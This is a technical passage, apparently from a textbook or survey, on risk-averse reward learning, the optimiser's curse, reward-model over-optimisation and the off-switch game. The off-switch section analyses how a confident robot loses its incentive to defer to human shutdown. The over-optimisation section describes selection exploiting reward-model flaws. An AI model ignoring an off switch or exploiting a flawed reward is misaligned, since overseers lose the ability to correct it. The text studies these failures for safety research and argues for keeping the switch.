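Brown and colleagues say that planning for the worst case, or maximin, is well known to produce overly conservative policies. Their example is a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway because it plans only for improbable disasters. The criticism covers two faults. One improbable reward function can determine the plan, and maximin focuses on whichever reward function has the lowest returns, even if the choice of policy hardly affects the return under it.

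Regret corrects the second fault but not the first. Measuring returns against a baseline policy, such as the demonstrator's, also removes the arbitrary zero and guarantees that the plan does at least as well as the baseline under every sample. But if the samples disagree about the sign of every feature's weight, the planner can only copy the baseline.

CVaR corrects the first fault because it limits the influence of improbable reward functions, but it still depends on where each reward function's zero is set. A planner can correct both faults by minimising the average regret over the worst part of the posterior. This only requires replacing each return v_i in BROIL's linear programme with v_i minus the best return under sample i.

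The park example shows the effect for a tail of 10 per cent. Crossing has a CVaR of −1.10 when measured by returns, and the detour has −1, so a planner that considers only the tail takes the detour. When measured by regret, crossing loses 3 points in the 2.7 per cent of the posterior where the lawn is newly seeded and nothing elsewhere. Its average regret over the worst tenth is therefore 0.82. The detour loses 3 points in more than half of the posterior, so its average over the worst tenth is 3. The planner now crosses, and changing the zero point of the rewards cannot reverse that choice. The choice still depends on the unit of reward, as it does under every rule in this section.

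The argument for ignoring probabilities is strongest for a feature like lava, about which the designer's reward function contains no evidence. The posterior for lava is then the same as the prior, and few designers could defend the probabilities in their prior. But a worst-case planner still depends on the lowest reward the prior allows, so the designer must decide how bad lava could be, even without knowing how likely it is to be dangerous. If each extra step lowers the total reward by 0.1, the planner will take about 10 extra steps to avoid one lava cell when the lowest possible reward for lava is −1, and about 100 when it is −10.

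## Does risk-averse planning improve behaviour in experiments?

If the posterior is correct, a cautious planner can't earn more reward on average than a planner that finds the best policy for the posterior mean. If a cautious planner does earn more in an experiment, and not by chance, then the posterior was inaccurate, training on the mean reward didn't find the best policy, or the single true reward in the test was an unusual draw from the posterior. When the posterior is correct, the benefit of caution is that it improves the worst results, and measuring this requires many true rewards and a plan for each. The 2020 and 2021 experiments described here used one true reward or none.

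### What caution costs under the planner's own beliefs

In 2020 Brown and colleagues tried BROIL on the factory problem. A machine passes through four stages of ageing, and at each stage the owner either replaces parts or does nothing. Both costs are uncertain. Doing nothing is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive, and the rare large costs grow as the machine ages. There were no demonstrations, so the planner used a prior, represented by 2,000 sampled cost functions. The tail was 1 per cent of these samples, or 20 cost functions.

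At λ = 1 the policy never replaced anything, because doing nothing had the lower expected cost. At λ = 0 it replaced parts with some probability in the second and third stages and always in the fourth. The cautious policies gave up a little expected return for a large gain in CVaR. BROIL is designed to make that trade, so the experiment only shows how favourable the trade was under one invented prior. An average over 20 samples from a distribution with rare large costs is also noisy, and Brown and colleagues report no check against new samples.

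Their second experiment included a demonstration in a small grid of white and red cells with an exit. The costs of both colours were unknown. The demonstrator walked to the exit over white cells only. The demonstration didn't cover the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out led through red. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 posterior samples and used a tail of 5 per cent.

With risk-averse planning at λ = 0, the version of BROIL that measures margins over the demonstrator avoided red cells completely, while the version based on returns took a shortcut through one. A simplified example shows why. Suppose the shortcut crosses one red and two white cells, the route that avoids red crosses five white cells, and the demonstrator crossed four white cells. The first reward function gives a penalty of 0.6 for each white cell and 0.8 for each red cell, and the second gives penalties of 0.1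 and 1.

| Route | Return under the first reward | Return under the second reward | Lowest return | Lowest margin over the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −2.0 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| White route | −3.0 | −0.5 | −3.0 | −0.6 |

The lowest returns occur when white cells carry a large penalty, so the planner that uses returns favours a short path. The demonstrator also incurred this penalty, so it largely cancels out in the margins, leaving red cells as the main risk.

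Brown and colleagues compared these policies with LPAL and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Both methods try to match the demonstrator's feature totals, and both produced highly random policies. The LPAL policy avoided red but didn't always leave the grid quickly. The maximum entropy policy sometimes took shortcuts and sometimes moved away from the exit. BROIL had a higher expected return and a better CVaR than either.

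This result is weak evidence that BROIL behaves better. Brown and colleagues chose not to fix a true reward and instead scored every policy over the posterior that BROIL had used for planning. The comparison also disadvantaged LPAL, which can only match the demonstrator without information about which features are good. A policy planned with the posterior mean would also have beaten both competitors on expected return, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of caution.

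Javed and colleagues made similar checks of PG-BROIL in 2021, using priors they had written themselves. In one task, a cart on a track earned b times its position, with seven equally likely values of b from −1 to 0.2. One unit to the left of the centre, the cart earns 0.4 on average and −0.2 in the worst case. A 5 per cent tail contains only the worst of seven equally likely cases, so a planner with λ = 0 should keep the cart at the centre, where it earns nothing whatever the value of b. As they lowered λ, CVaR rose and expected return fell. In another task, a robot arm could enter a region with an 80 per cent chance of a bonus of 2 and a 10 per cent chance of a penalty of 2. It entered less often at lower values of λ, although the region was worth 1.4 on average. These results show that the training method works as its objective specifies, but not that the objective is the right one.

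Javed and colleagues also found that λ had little or no effect on behaviour when the tail was 20 per cent or more.

### Learning from three preferences

The most striking result in favour of risk-averse planning comes from Javed and colleagues' experiment with TrashBot, a simulated robot meant to pick up rubbish in a white area without straying into the grey border. One of the researchers drove the robot by remote control, and the learner received three pairs of recorded runs and was told which run in each pair was better. It assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three features: being in the white area, being in the grey area, and picking up a piece of rubbish.

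The experiment compared PG-BROIL with five other methods. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's actions. GAIL trains a policy until a classifier can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's, and RAIL is a version of GAIL that guards against bad outcomes caused by randomness in the environment. These three received only the better run from each pair. The other two methods, like PG-BROIL, used the preferences. One planned with the reward that made the stated preferences most probable, and the other with the posterior mean reward. The table gives averages per 100-step episode, with standard deviations, from ten training runs.

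| Method | Pieces of rubbish | Steps in the grey area |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 |
| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 |
| Maximum-likelihood reward | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 |
| Posterior mean reward | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 |
| PG-BROIL, λ = 0.8 | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |

PG-BROIL collected five times as much as the planner that used the mean. Choosing λ after the test inflates PG-BROIL's result, but probably doesn't explain such a large gap on its own.

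The figures for the grey area are less reliable. In a second comparison by Javed and colleagues, with the same amount of training, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces of rubbish but spent 2.04 steps in the grey area, twenty times the figure above and more than either of the other preference-based methods. GAIL with 82 times as much training spent only 0.35 steps there, but still collected just 3.3 pieces.

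### Why planning with the mean failed in TrashBot

Javed and colleagues examined the learned rewards to explain the results. In the better runs, the robot had spent most of its time in the white area, so the learner couldn't distinguish a preference for being there from a preference for the rubbish. The maximum-likelihood reward gave a large weight to rubbish and a small positive one to the white area. Javed and colleagues suspect that training got stuck in a local maximum, where the robot earned its reward by staying in the white area. The mean reward gave the two features about equal weight, so the robot had little incentive to go after rubbish.

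Many individual posterior samples gave the white area a negative weight. A robot that stays there does badly under those samples, so a cautious planner has to find something better to do. In one training run, the weights of the white area and rubbish had a correlation of −0.46 across the 20 samples, so samples that penalised idling tended to give rubbish a higher weight.

At first sight this conflicts with the theorem that planning with the mean gives the highest expected return. The table suggests that it doesn't. Let both the white area and a piece of rubbish be worth w under the mean reward, let a step in the grey area cost g, and count every other step as white. In 100 steps, the robot trained on the mean then earned about

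98.8w + 1.6w − 1.2g = 100.4w − 1.2g

and the PG-BROIL robot about

99.9w + 8.4w − 0.1g = 108.3w − 0.1g

By a rough calculation, the cautious robot did better even when scored by the mean reward. The calculation ignores discounting and combines averages from ten training runs. If the result is close, the robot trained on the mean reward never found the best policy for it, and the theorem applies only to that policy.

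Training may have stalled because a robot that stays in the white area and ignores the rubbish already earns 100w, more than nine tenths of what the PG-BROIL robot earned. Risk aversion changed the relative value of the two features. With 20 samples and a 5 per cent tail, PG-BROIL in effect trains on λ times the mean reward plus 1 − λ times the reward under which the current policy does worst. If the mean weights are 0.3 for each feature, and the worst sample for an idle robot has −0.4 for the white area and 0.6 for rubbish, then at λ = 0.8 the robot trains on weights of 0.16 and 0.36. A piece of rubbish is then worth more than twice as much as a step in the white area, instead of the same amount.

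On this reading, caution mainly helped with training, and a better optimiser might have found a good policy for the mean reward as well. Javed and colleagues gave only GAIL extra training, so their results can't show whether this reading is correct. The score also reflects only the intention of the person who drove the robot, and even a perfectly trained policy for the mean reward might not do best under that person's reward.

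Atari Boxing, their other task with three preferences, is a clearer case of an error in the mean reward. The features recorded whether the player had hit its opponent, been hit, or kept its distance. The mean and maximum-likelihood rewards both weighted landing punches heavily and did not account for the risk of being hit. The game's score subtracts punches received from punches landed, so a player that stands close and trades punches gains little. PG-BROIL optimized for several rewards together, which meant both landing punches and avoiding them. It scored 23.9, with a standard deviation of 13.5, and no other method scored above 1.7. Here too, they chose λ after the test, and they did only three training runs.

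### Features that the demonstrations don't contain

A cautious planner should have its clearest advantage when it meets something the evidence doesn't cover, like the lava in the inverse reward design experiments. Javed and colleagues tested this with the robot arm, now learning its task from five preferences. The arm never entered one region in the recorded runs, but in the tests the target moved around, and that region sometimes lay between the arm and the target. Every posterior sample gave the target a strongly positive weight, but the weights for the region ranged from −1 to +1.

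Over 200 steps, the arm spent an average of 1.7 steps in the region when trained with PG-BROIL, 13.5 when trained on the mean reward, and 28.4 when trained on the maximum-likelihood reward. It also spent more steps at the target with PG-BROIL than with the mean reward (102 compared with 94.5), but the standard deviations were above 60, and each method had only three training runs. With GAIL and RAIL, the arm also hardly entered the region, but it spent only about 5 steps at the target.

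Risk-averse planning's advantage over planning with the mean reward may come partly from the small number of samples. The mean and the maximum-likelihood reward both gave the region a positive weight, which made it attractive. But the preferences contained no evidence about the region, so under a prior symmetric around zero, its exact mean weight is zero. The average of 20 weights drawn uniformly between −1 and +1 typically differs from zero by about 0.13, in either direction. A planner using the exact mean would still cross the region when that was quicker, but it wouldn't go there for the reward.

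The preferences give no reason to avoid the region, and in the earlier version of the same task it usually carried a bonus. The test still counts every step in the region as a failure, so caution could only help, as with the lava.

In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) studied a ground vehicle that learns which terrain to drive on. All the tests were in a simulated village, with perfect terrain labels from the simulator and a map made in advance, so they don't show how well the method would work in the field. A person first drove the vehicle almost entirely on asphalt, in a part of the village with some grass but no mud. The vehicle then had to reach goals in places with mud.

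The learner considered 64 reward functions, in which asphalt, grass and mud could each have a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1. To choose a single weight for each terrain, it measured the spread of the posterior over that terrain's weight, from 0 (certain) to 1 (all values equally probable). If the spread was below a threshold, it used the posterior mean. Otherwise, it used the lowest allowed weight, −2.

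Ellis and colleagues compared this method, under a uniform and an informed prior, with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They ran each combination five times.

| Test | Share of time in mud: maximum entropy | Uniform prior | Informed prior | Path length: maximum entropy | Uniform prior | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 21% | 6% | 327 | 336 | 343 |
| 2 | 17% | 0% | 0% | 267 | 436 | 431 |
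| 3 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 465 | 455 | 493 |

The Bayesian vehicles spent less time in mud in every test. Avoiding mud made their route much longer only in the second test, where it grew by more than 60 per cent.

However, the cautious rule never applied in this test, because the spread for mud was 0.981 under the uniform prior and 0.797 under the informed one, both below the threshold of 0.99. Every weight was therefore a posterior mean, so Ellis and colleagues compared planning with the mean against planning with a point estimate.

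The weight for mud came from the prior, because the demonstrations contained no mud. The four values allowed for that weight average −0.5. The uniform prior also excludes reward functions that give all three terrains the same weight. Since the posterior was almost certain that asphalt was worth 1, this exclusion ruled out grass and mud both being worth 1, which lowered the mean for mud. If grass would have had a 44 per cent chance of being worth 1 without the exclusion, mud's weight has a mean of −0.687 and a spread of 0.981, exactly as reported. The maximum entropy method left mud at its starting value of 0 and gave grass −0.304, so the vehicle using that method preferred mud to grass. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that a different starting value might have prevented this kind of mistake, though it wouldn't solve the general problem.

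A stricter threshold could have led to worse behaviour. At 0.95, the rule would have set both grass and mud to −2 under the uniform prior, so the vehicle's route would not have depended on which of the two it crossed. Replacing every uncertain weight with the worst value discards the little information the demonstrations gave about grass.

### A test with a hundred true rewards

In August 2026 Bajgar and colleagues compared the two kinds of planning on 100 random grids of 64 cells, each with its own true reward. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator gave five demonstrations of at most five steps, so the demonstrations covered at most 25 cells. The learner was given the demonstrator's beta and the distribution the rewards were drawn from. Its prior still didn't quite match the environment, because it didn't reflect that the most rewarding tenth of the cells also ended the episode.

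They computed the posterior with the ValueWalk sampler, which comes close to the exact posterior, with their own approximation QVIRL, and with the older approximation AVRIL. For each posterior they planned once with the mean reward and once for CVaR over the worst 10 per cent. A random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100 under each grid's true reward. The last two columns use the ValueWalk posterior to evaluate all the policies.

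| Policy | True return | Expected return under the posterior | CVaR under the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 ± 1.8 | 112.1 ± 2.8 | 59.9 ± 2.8 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 ± 1.3 | 107.7 ± 3.0 | 62.1 ± 2.3 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 ± 2.1 | 106.4 ± 3.2 | 49.0 ± 3.9 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 ± 1.9 | 89.6 ± 3.3 | 49.7 ± 2.8 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 ± 4.8 | 5.4 ± 2.7 | −86.3 ± 3.4 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 ± 1.1 | 27.1 ± 1.4 | 14.0 ± 1.3 |

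The ± figures are standard errors. Returns in the middle column can exceed 100 because the posterior includes reward functions under which a higher return was achievable than under the true one.

With the nearly exact posterior, risk-averse planning made almost no difference to the average true return. It raised CVaR by 2.2 points, less than the standard errors, and lowered the expected return under the posterior by 4.4. One reason may be that planning with the mean was already fairly cautious. The prior mean for a cell was −1, so planning with the mean penalised unknown cells. By comparison, the optimal policy for the true reward had a CVaR of −4.1, because it passed through cells that were risky under the posterior.

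The standard errors suggest a possible benefit of caution that the averages don't show. Over 100 grids, standard errors of 1.8 and 1.3 correspond to standard deviations of about 18 and 13, so the true returns of the cautious policies had the same average but varied less. Bajgar and colleagues don't report the worst true returns, so we can't tell whether the cautious policies had fewer bad results or fewer very good ones.

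Optimising CVaR lowered the expected return under the posterior with ValueWalk and QVIRL but raised it from 5.4 to 27.1 with AVRIL, although they write that it lowered mean return "for all methods". The true return with AVRIL rose even more, from worse than random to 36.7. AVRIL's posterior was overconfident and far from the reference, so its mean was a poor basis for planning, and a planner that relied less on the mean did better.

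However, caution does not always compensate for an inaccurate posterior. QVIRL's posterior was also approximate, though much more accurate, and planning cautiously with it lowered the true return by about 4 points and left CVaR almost unchanged. Bajgar and colleagues take this as a sign that QVIRL represents the tail, which a CVaR planner relies on, less accurately than the mean. The cautious AVRIL policy also achieved only about half the return of QVIRL with the mean. It is therefore better to improve the posterior, where possible, before adjusting λ.

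### When caution paid

Risk-averse planning improved the measured behaviour in tasks with three to five preferences, a feature the evidence didn't cover, or a badly wrong posterior. In these tasks, the mean reward was a poor guide to the true reward, or training on it had failed. The average gain disappeared when the posterior was nearly exact, as expected from the theorem.

The experiments with the robot arm support a cautious plan when the posterior samples differ on the sign of a feature the robot is about to encounter and mistakes there would be serious. If a policy trained on the mean reward performs badly, it makes sense to check the training first, for example by scoring the cautious policy under the mean reward. If the cautious policy scores higher than the policy trained on that reward, as it seems to have done in TrashBot, the problem lies in the optimiser.

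None of these experiments measured how the benefit changes with the amount of evidence. Measuring that would require repeating the 100-grid design with different numbers of demonstrations, fixing λ before the test, and reporting the worst true returns alongside the average. The unfamiliar features would also have to be good in some grids and bad in others, so that a planner that avoids everything new gets a lower return when it misses good ones.

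## What goes wrong when the estimated reward is treated as the true one?

Engineers have used inverse reinforcement learning to plan routes in Google Maps and to drive cars through heavy traffic. Bajgar and colleagues note in their 2026 paper on QVIRL that systems that work at this scale generally learn only a point estimate of the reward. A planner that treats this estimate as the true reward tends to overestimate the return of the policy it selects, because searching for the highest estimated return favours policies whose return is overestimated. It also has no reason to ask a question or let a person stop it, because it treats the reward as fully known.

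### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a planner must choose among n options. Option i has a true value μ_i, which the planner doesn't know, and an estimated value V_i. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. The planner takes the option with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the chosen option will still, on average, turn out worse than its estimate. To see why, call the chosen option k and the truly best option m. Then

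V_k − μ_k ≥ V_k − μ_m ≥ V_m − μ_m

The first inequality holds because m is at least as good as k, and the second because k has the highest estimate. The right-hand side is the error in the estimate of one fixed option, so its average is zero. The left-hand side is the amount by which the planner overrates its choice, and it is at least as large as the right-hand side, so its average can't be negative. That average is positive whenever errors can change which option has the highest estimate.

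The effect grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the option with the highest estimate is overestimated by an average of 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.54 with ten and 3.24 with a thousand.

The chosen option's value is overestimated less when the options' true values are further apart, because estimation errors then change the choice less often. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, and the planner picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. When they lie three standard deviations apart, the overestimate falls to 0.07, and the planner picks the best option 98 per cent of the time. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for the first overestimate because of a mistake in the simulation, which Smith and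 Winkler (2007) corrected.

A planner can overrate an option and still choose well. If ten options are equally good, it loses nothing by picking the one with the highest estimate, although it may then commit too many resources to that option or go ahead when it should have done nothing. The choice itself gets worse when some estimates are noisier than others, because the planner then picks the options with the noisiest estimates too often. This is the usual situation in inverse reinforcement learning, where demonstrations cover some states well and others hardly at all.

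Errors that affect all the options equally do no such harm. Smith and Winkler describe two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the planner picks that option. If the errors always agree, the chosen option's estimate is too high as often as it is too low, so the overestimate averages zero. Similarly, two routes that cross the same bridge share any error in the bridge's estimated reward, so only errors in the parts where the routes differ can mislead the planner when choosing between them.

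### Why the posterior mean escapes

A maximum-likelihood estimate is the value that makes the data most probable, without using a prior. When a measurement V_i is the true value plus normally distributed noise, the estimate is V_i itself, which is unbiased and therefore subject to the curse. The posterior mean moves each measurement towards the prior mean, and moves noisier measurements further.

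Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the planner knows this. If the measurement error has standard deviation s, the posterior mean is V / (1 + s²). Take one route that the demonstrations cover well and one that they barely touch:

| Route | Maximum-likelihood estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
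| Unfamiliar | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

A planner that uses the maximum-likelihood estimates takes the unfamiliar route, which has an estimated reward of 2.5 but yields only 0.5 on average. If it uses the posterior means instead, it takes the familiar route, where the estimated and average rewards are both 1.2.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a tutorial on Smith and Winkler's paper, gives a short proof that this works in general. Let k now be the option with the highest posterior mean. Given the data, k is fixed, and its true value averaged over the posterior is by definition its posterior mean. The expected surprise is therefore zero for every possible data set, and so zero overall. Choosing k is also at least as good on average as any other choice based on the same data, which is the mean-reward theorem with options in place of policies.

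The maximum-likelihood estimate is right on average over the measurements that a given true value could produce, whereas the posterior mean is right on average over the true values that could have produced the given measurements. A planner has the measurements but not the true values, so it needs an estimate of the second kind.

Using the correct prior doesn't always change the choice. If ten options have true values drawn from the distribution above and all the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 1, both planners pick the same option. On average, the maximum-likelihood planner expects 2.18 from it and the Bayesian planner expects 1.09, which is what both get.

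This protection depends on the prior. Suppose the planner assumes that the true values have a standard deviation of 3 when the standard deviation is really 1. It then multiplies each measurement by 0.9 instead of 0.5, so it expects 1.96 from the option it picks but still gets 1.09 on average. A flat prior gives back the maximum-likelihood estimates, with all of their overestimation. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that people who know little about a problem tend to choose priors that are too wide, so some overestimation usually remains. Smith and Winkler's remedy is a hierarchical prior, which also uses the estimates themselves to infer where typical values lie.

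A MAP estimate also uses the prior, but it reliably avoids the curse only when it equals the posterior mean, as it does for Gaussian posteriors.

Another remedy is to choose with one set of estimates and predict the result with a second, independent set. The errors that made the chosen option look good in the first set don't carry over to the second, so the prediction is unbiased. Machine learning researchers keep test data separate from training data for the same reason. A planner that works with posterior samples can do this by drawing fresh samples to evaluate its finished policy. Fresh samples correct for luck in the first draw, but they can't reveal an error in the posterior, because both sets come from it.

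Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, objects that the Bayesian remedy requires probability distributions that perhaps nobody can supply. He proposes choosing a value that would be good enough and taking the option that still reaches it under the largest error. If an option's error scales with s, its robustness is its estimate minus the required value, divided by s. With a required value of 1, the familiar route scores (1.5 − 1) / 0.5 = 1 and the unfamiliar one (2.5 − 1) / 2 = 0.75, so the planner takes the familiar route. If the required value is above about 1.17, the planner takes the unfamiliar route instead. The method replaces the prior with a decision about what is good enough, which a user may find easier to make, but the user must still know which estimates are noisy.

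### Over-optimisation in language models

Developers of language models meet the curse on a larger scale. They show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train a reward model, a neural network that gives every answer a score r. The standard assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the Boltzmann-rational model applied to a choice between two answers. Training normally finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, so the reward model is a point estimate, though it is learned from comparisons rather than demonstrations.

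In best-of-n sampling, the simplest way to use the reward model, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with equal variance, the winner's score tends to overstate its quality. Its true quality still rises with n, though more slowly than its score, so such errors can't explain a fall in quality as n grows.

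A rare, large error in the estimated reward can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except for one in a thousand, which exploits a flaw and gets a score of 10 although its true quality is −5. The quality of the other answers has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Answers to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
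| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | −2.0 |

The flaw hardly ever appears among ten answers, but among a thousand there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one answer exploits it, and an answer that does is always selected. The reward model would still look almost perfect in a test on typical answers, because 99.9 per cent of its scores are exactly right.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

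A Bayesian planner would hold a posterior over reward models and use its mean or its worse cases. Computing that posterior is impractical for networks of this size, so researchers approximate it with an ensemble, several reward models trained separately from different random starting points. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues reduced over-optimisation both by scoring each answer with the lowest score in the ensemble and by using the average minus a multiple of the variance. The first rule is a small-scale maximin, and the second resembles the variance penalty that Liampas tested on grids.

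In the table's example, an ensemble solves the problem if each member has a different flaw. An answer that exploits one member's flaw gets an ordinary score from the others, so its lowest score is ordinary too. If all members share the same flaw, the lowest score is still 10.

The members often do share errors, because they learn from the same comparisons and usually start from the same pretrained language model. If no comparison in the training data includes a certain kind of bad answer, none of the members learns that it is bad, and similar networks are likely to extrapolate in similar ways. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) reports that ensembles did better when their members differed in pretraining, not just in the final stage of training. Even these ensembles didn't eliminate over-optimisation, because all the members were wrong in the same way on some kinds of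 answer.

Adding members to the ensemble doesn't solve this. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, each with a variance of 0.5. Averaging five members gives an error variance of 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, and averaging a hundred still gives 0.505. Disagreement between members also doesn't reveal the shared part, because it reflects only the differences between their independent parts. If the evidence contains nothing about lava, samples from a posterior over explicit rewards disagree about lava as much as samples from the prior do, whereas ensemble members may agree about it without good reason.

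An error that raises every option's score equally doesn't change which option is chosen, but an error in one option's score that all the ensemble members share leads them all to the same wrong choice.

### What a question is worth

Ten equally promising options also show how much a planner can gain from more information. Suppose their true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the planner has no measurements. Whatever it picks is worth 0 on average. If it could learn all ten values first, it would pick the best, worth 1.54 on average, so it should give up at most 1.54 in value to learn them. This equals the average disappointment calculated earlier, where the draws were errors, because both calculations average the highest of ten random draws.

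This gain is the value of information. Suppose an action is worth +10 or −10 with equal probability, doing nothing is worth 0, and asking which value is correct reduces the reward by 1. Without asking, the planner's expected reward is 0 whether it acts or not. If it asks, it acts half the time and gains 10, and does nothing the other half, for an average of 5. Subtracting 1 for the question leaves 4.

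A planner that uses a point estimate of the reward never asks what the action is worth. If its estimate is +10, it expects the answer to be +10, so it predicts that asking would lose a point without changing its plan. It acts without asking and gets 0 on average. If its estimate is the posterior mean of 0, it is indifferent between acting and doing nothing, but it still sees no use in asking. This is consistent with the mean-reward theorem, which assumes that the planner can't learn more about the reward before it finishes acting.

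An answer can be worth at most the expected regret of the best current policy, because perfect knowledge of the reward would remove all of that regret. In the park, crossing has a 2.7 per cent chance of a regret of 3, so a risk-neutral walker should give up at most 0.08 points to find out whether the lawn is newly seeded.

A cautious walker, who would otherwise take the detour worth −1, gains much more from the same answer. The walker could cross in the 97 per cent of cases where the lawn is not newly seeded, which would raise the average return by 2.07, to 1.07. The CVaR over the worst 5 per cent would also improve, from −1 to −0.55. Learning whether a risk is real should therefore be more valuable to a planner that gives up more to avoid it.

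Real people answer less reliably. If the person in the ±10 example answers correctly with probability q, the net gain from asking is 10q − 6 points, which is 3 points at q = 0.9 and zero at q = 0.6.

Another demonstration gives weaker evidence about the reward, and a planner that considers it alone can miss its value. Suppose the planner in the park could watch the demonstrator make a second trip. If the demonstrator crosses again, the planner will cross. If the demonstrator takes the detour, the mean reward for crossing falls to −0.32, which is still above −1, so the planner will cross anyway. The second trip can't change the decision, so it is worth nothing on its own, and a planner that values trips one at a time would never watch it. But if the planner watches two more trips and both are detours, the mean falls to −1.71 and the planner will take the detour. This happens with a probability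 of 5.7 per cent, and the two trips together are worth 0.04 points, about half the value of knowing for certain.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, applies this reasoning to a robot that a person may want to stop. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it continue or switch it off. The action is worth U to the person, but the robot is uncertain about U. Being off is worth 0.

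If the person knows U and always decides correctly, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), since the person stops the robot exactly when U is negative. The robot's incentive to defer is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the value of information for a question that carries no penalty for asking. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being above 0 and some to U being below 0. In the ±10 example it is 5. For a robot with a point estimate it is 0, so even the slightest penalty for waiting makes the robot ignore the switch.

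People sometimes press the switch by mistake, or fail to press it in time. Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 with probability p, which is at least one half, and −10 otherwise, and that the person decides correctly with probability q in either case. Deferring changes the outcome only when the person stops the robot. With probability (1 − p)q this prevents a loss of 10, and with probability p(1 − q) it throws away a gain of 10. Deferring is better than acting if

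(1 − p)q > p(1 − q), that is, if q > p

The robot thus defers when the person's reliability exceeds the robot's confidence. This rule depends on the stakes being equal. If the bad outcome were −100, deferring to a less reliable person would be worthwhile.

The standard reply is that such deference fades as the robot sees more demonstrations, because its posterior narrows and p rises while the person's reliability stays the same. A robot with p = 0.9 defers to a person with q = 0.95. At p = 0.99 it acts without waiting, because acting has an expected value of 9.8 and deferring has one of 9.4.

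Even with a person who never makes a mistake, the incentive shrinks quickly. Suppose the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10:

| Standard deviation of the robot's beliefs | Incentive to defer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.04 |
| 2.5 | 0.00002 |

Halving the uncertainty cuts the incentive by a factor of about 20, and halving it again cuts the incentive by a further factor of more than 2,000. As the uncertainty shrinks, the incentive soon falls below any realistic loss from waiting.

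People want an off switch mostly for the case in which the robot is confident but wrong, which can happen when its model of the demonstrator is wrong. This is a reason to keep the switch even though one can argue that a robot with an accurate posterior should stop deferring at this point, since it is right 99 per cent of the time. Uncertainty about the reward gives a robot a reason to accept correction while it is learning. If designers want to be able to stop it afterwards, they need to give it another reason to comply, such as a fixed rule that it must.

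### Choosing what to ask

Active inverse reinforcement learning applies the value of information to demonstrations. The learner chooses a situation, the demonstrator shows what to do there, and the learner updates its posterior and chooses again. Calculating the exact value of asking about a situation takes a lot of computation, because the learner would have to update its posterior and plan again for every possible demonstration. Most methods therefore rank situations by a simpler score, and some of these scores have serious faults.

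One of the first methods for choosing which state to ask the demonstrator about, from Lopes and colleagues in 2009, selects the state where the learner is most uncertain about the demonstrator's action probabilities. Bajgar and colleagues showed in 2025 how this can waste questions. In one state of their example, the first action is equally likely to be worth 5 or 7, and the second is worth 1. In the other state, each action independently has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 3 and is otherwise worth 2. With a beta of 2, the first state scores 1.0 for uncertainty and the second 0.86, so the method asks about the first, where the learner already knows what to do. The answer would also reveal almost nothing, because the demonstrator picks the first action more than 99.9 per cent of the time whether it is worth 5 or 7. Knowing the rewards in the second state, by contrast, would raise the learner's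 expected reward by 0.09.

A 2023 method by Kweon and colleagues requests whole trajectories from places where the demonstrator's actions are hardest to predict. But actions are also unpredictable when they are equally good. Bajgar and colleagues tested the method in a grid with a jail, a cell that the agent can't leave. Every action there has the same value, so the demonstrator chooses at random, and no number of demonstrations makes the choice more predictable. The method requested trajectories from the jail every time and learned nothing useful.

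*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by considering the consequences of a wrong estimate. Its method, ActiveVaR, plans a policy with the MAP estimate and uses the posterior samples to compute the VaR of that policy's regret from each state. It asks the demonstrator for the right action in the state with the highest VaR, so it would never ask about the jail, where no action has any regret. It stops when the highest VaR falls below a chosen threshold.

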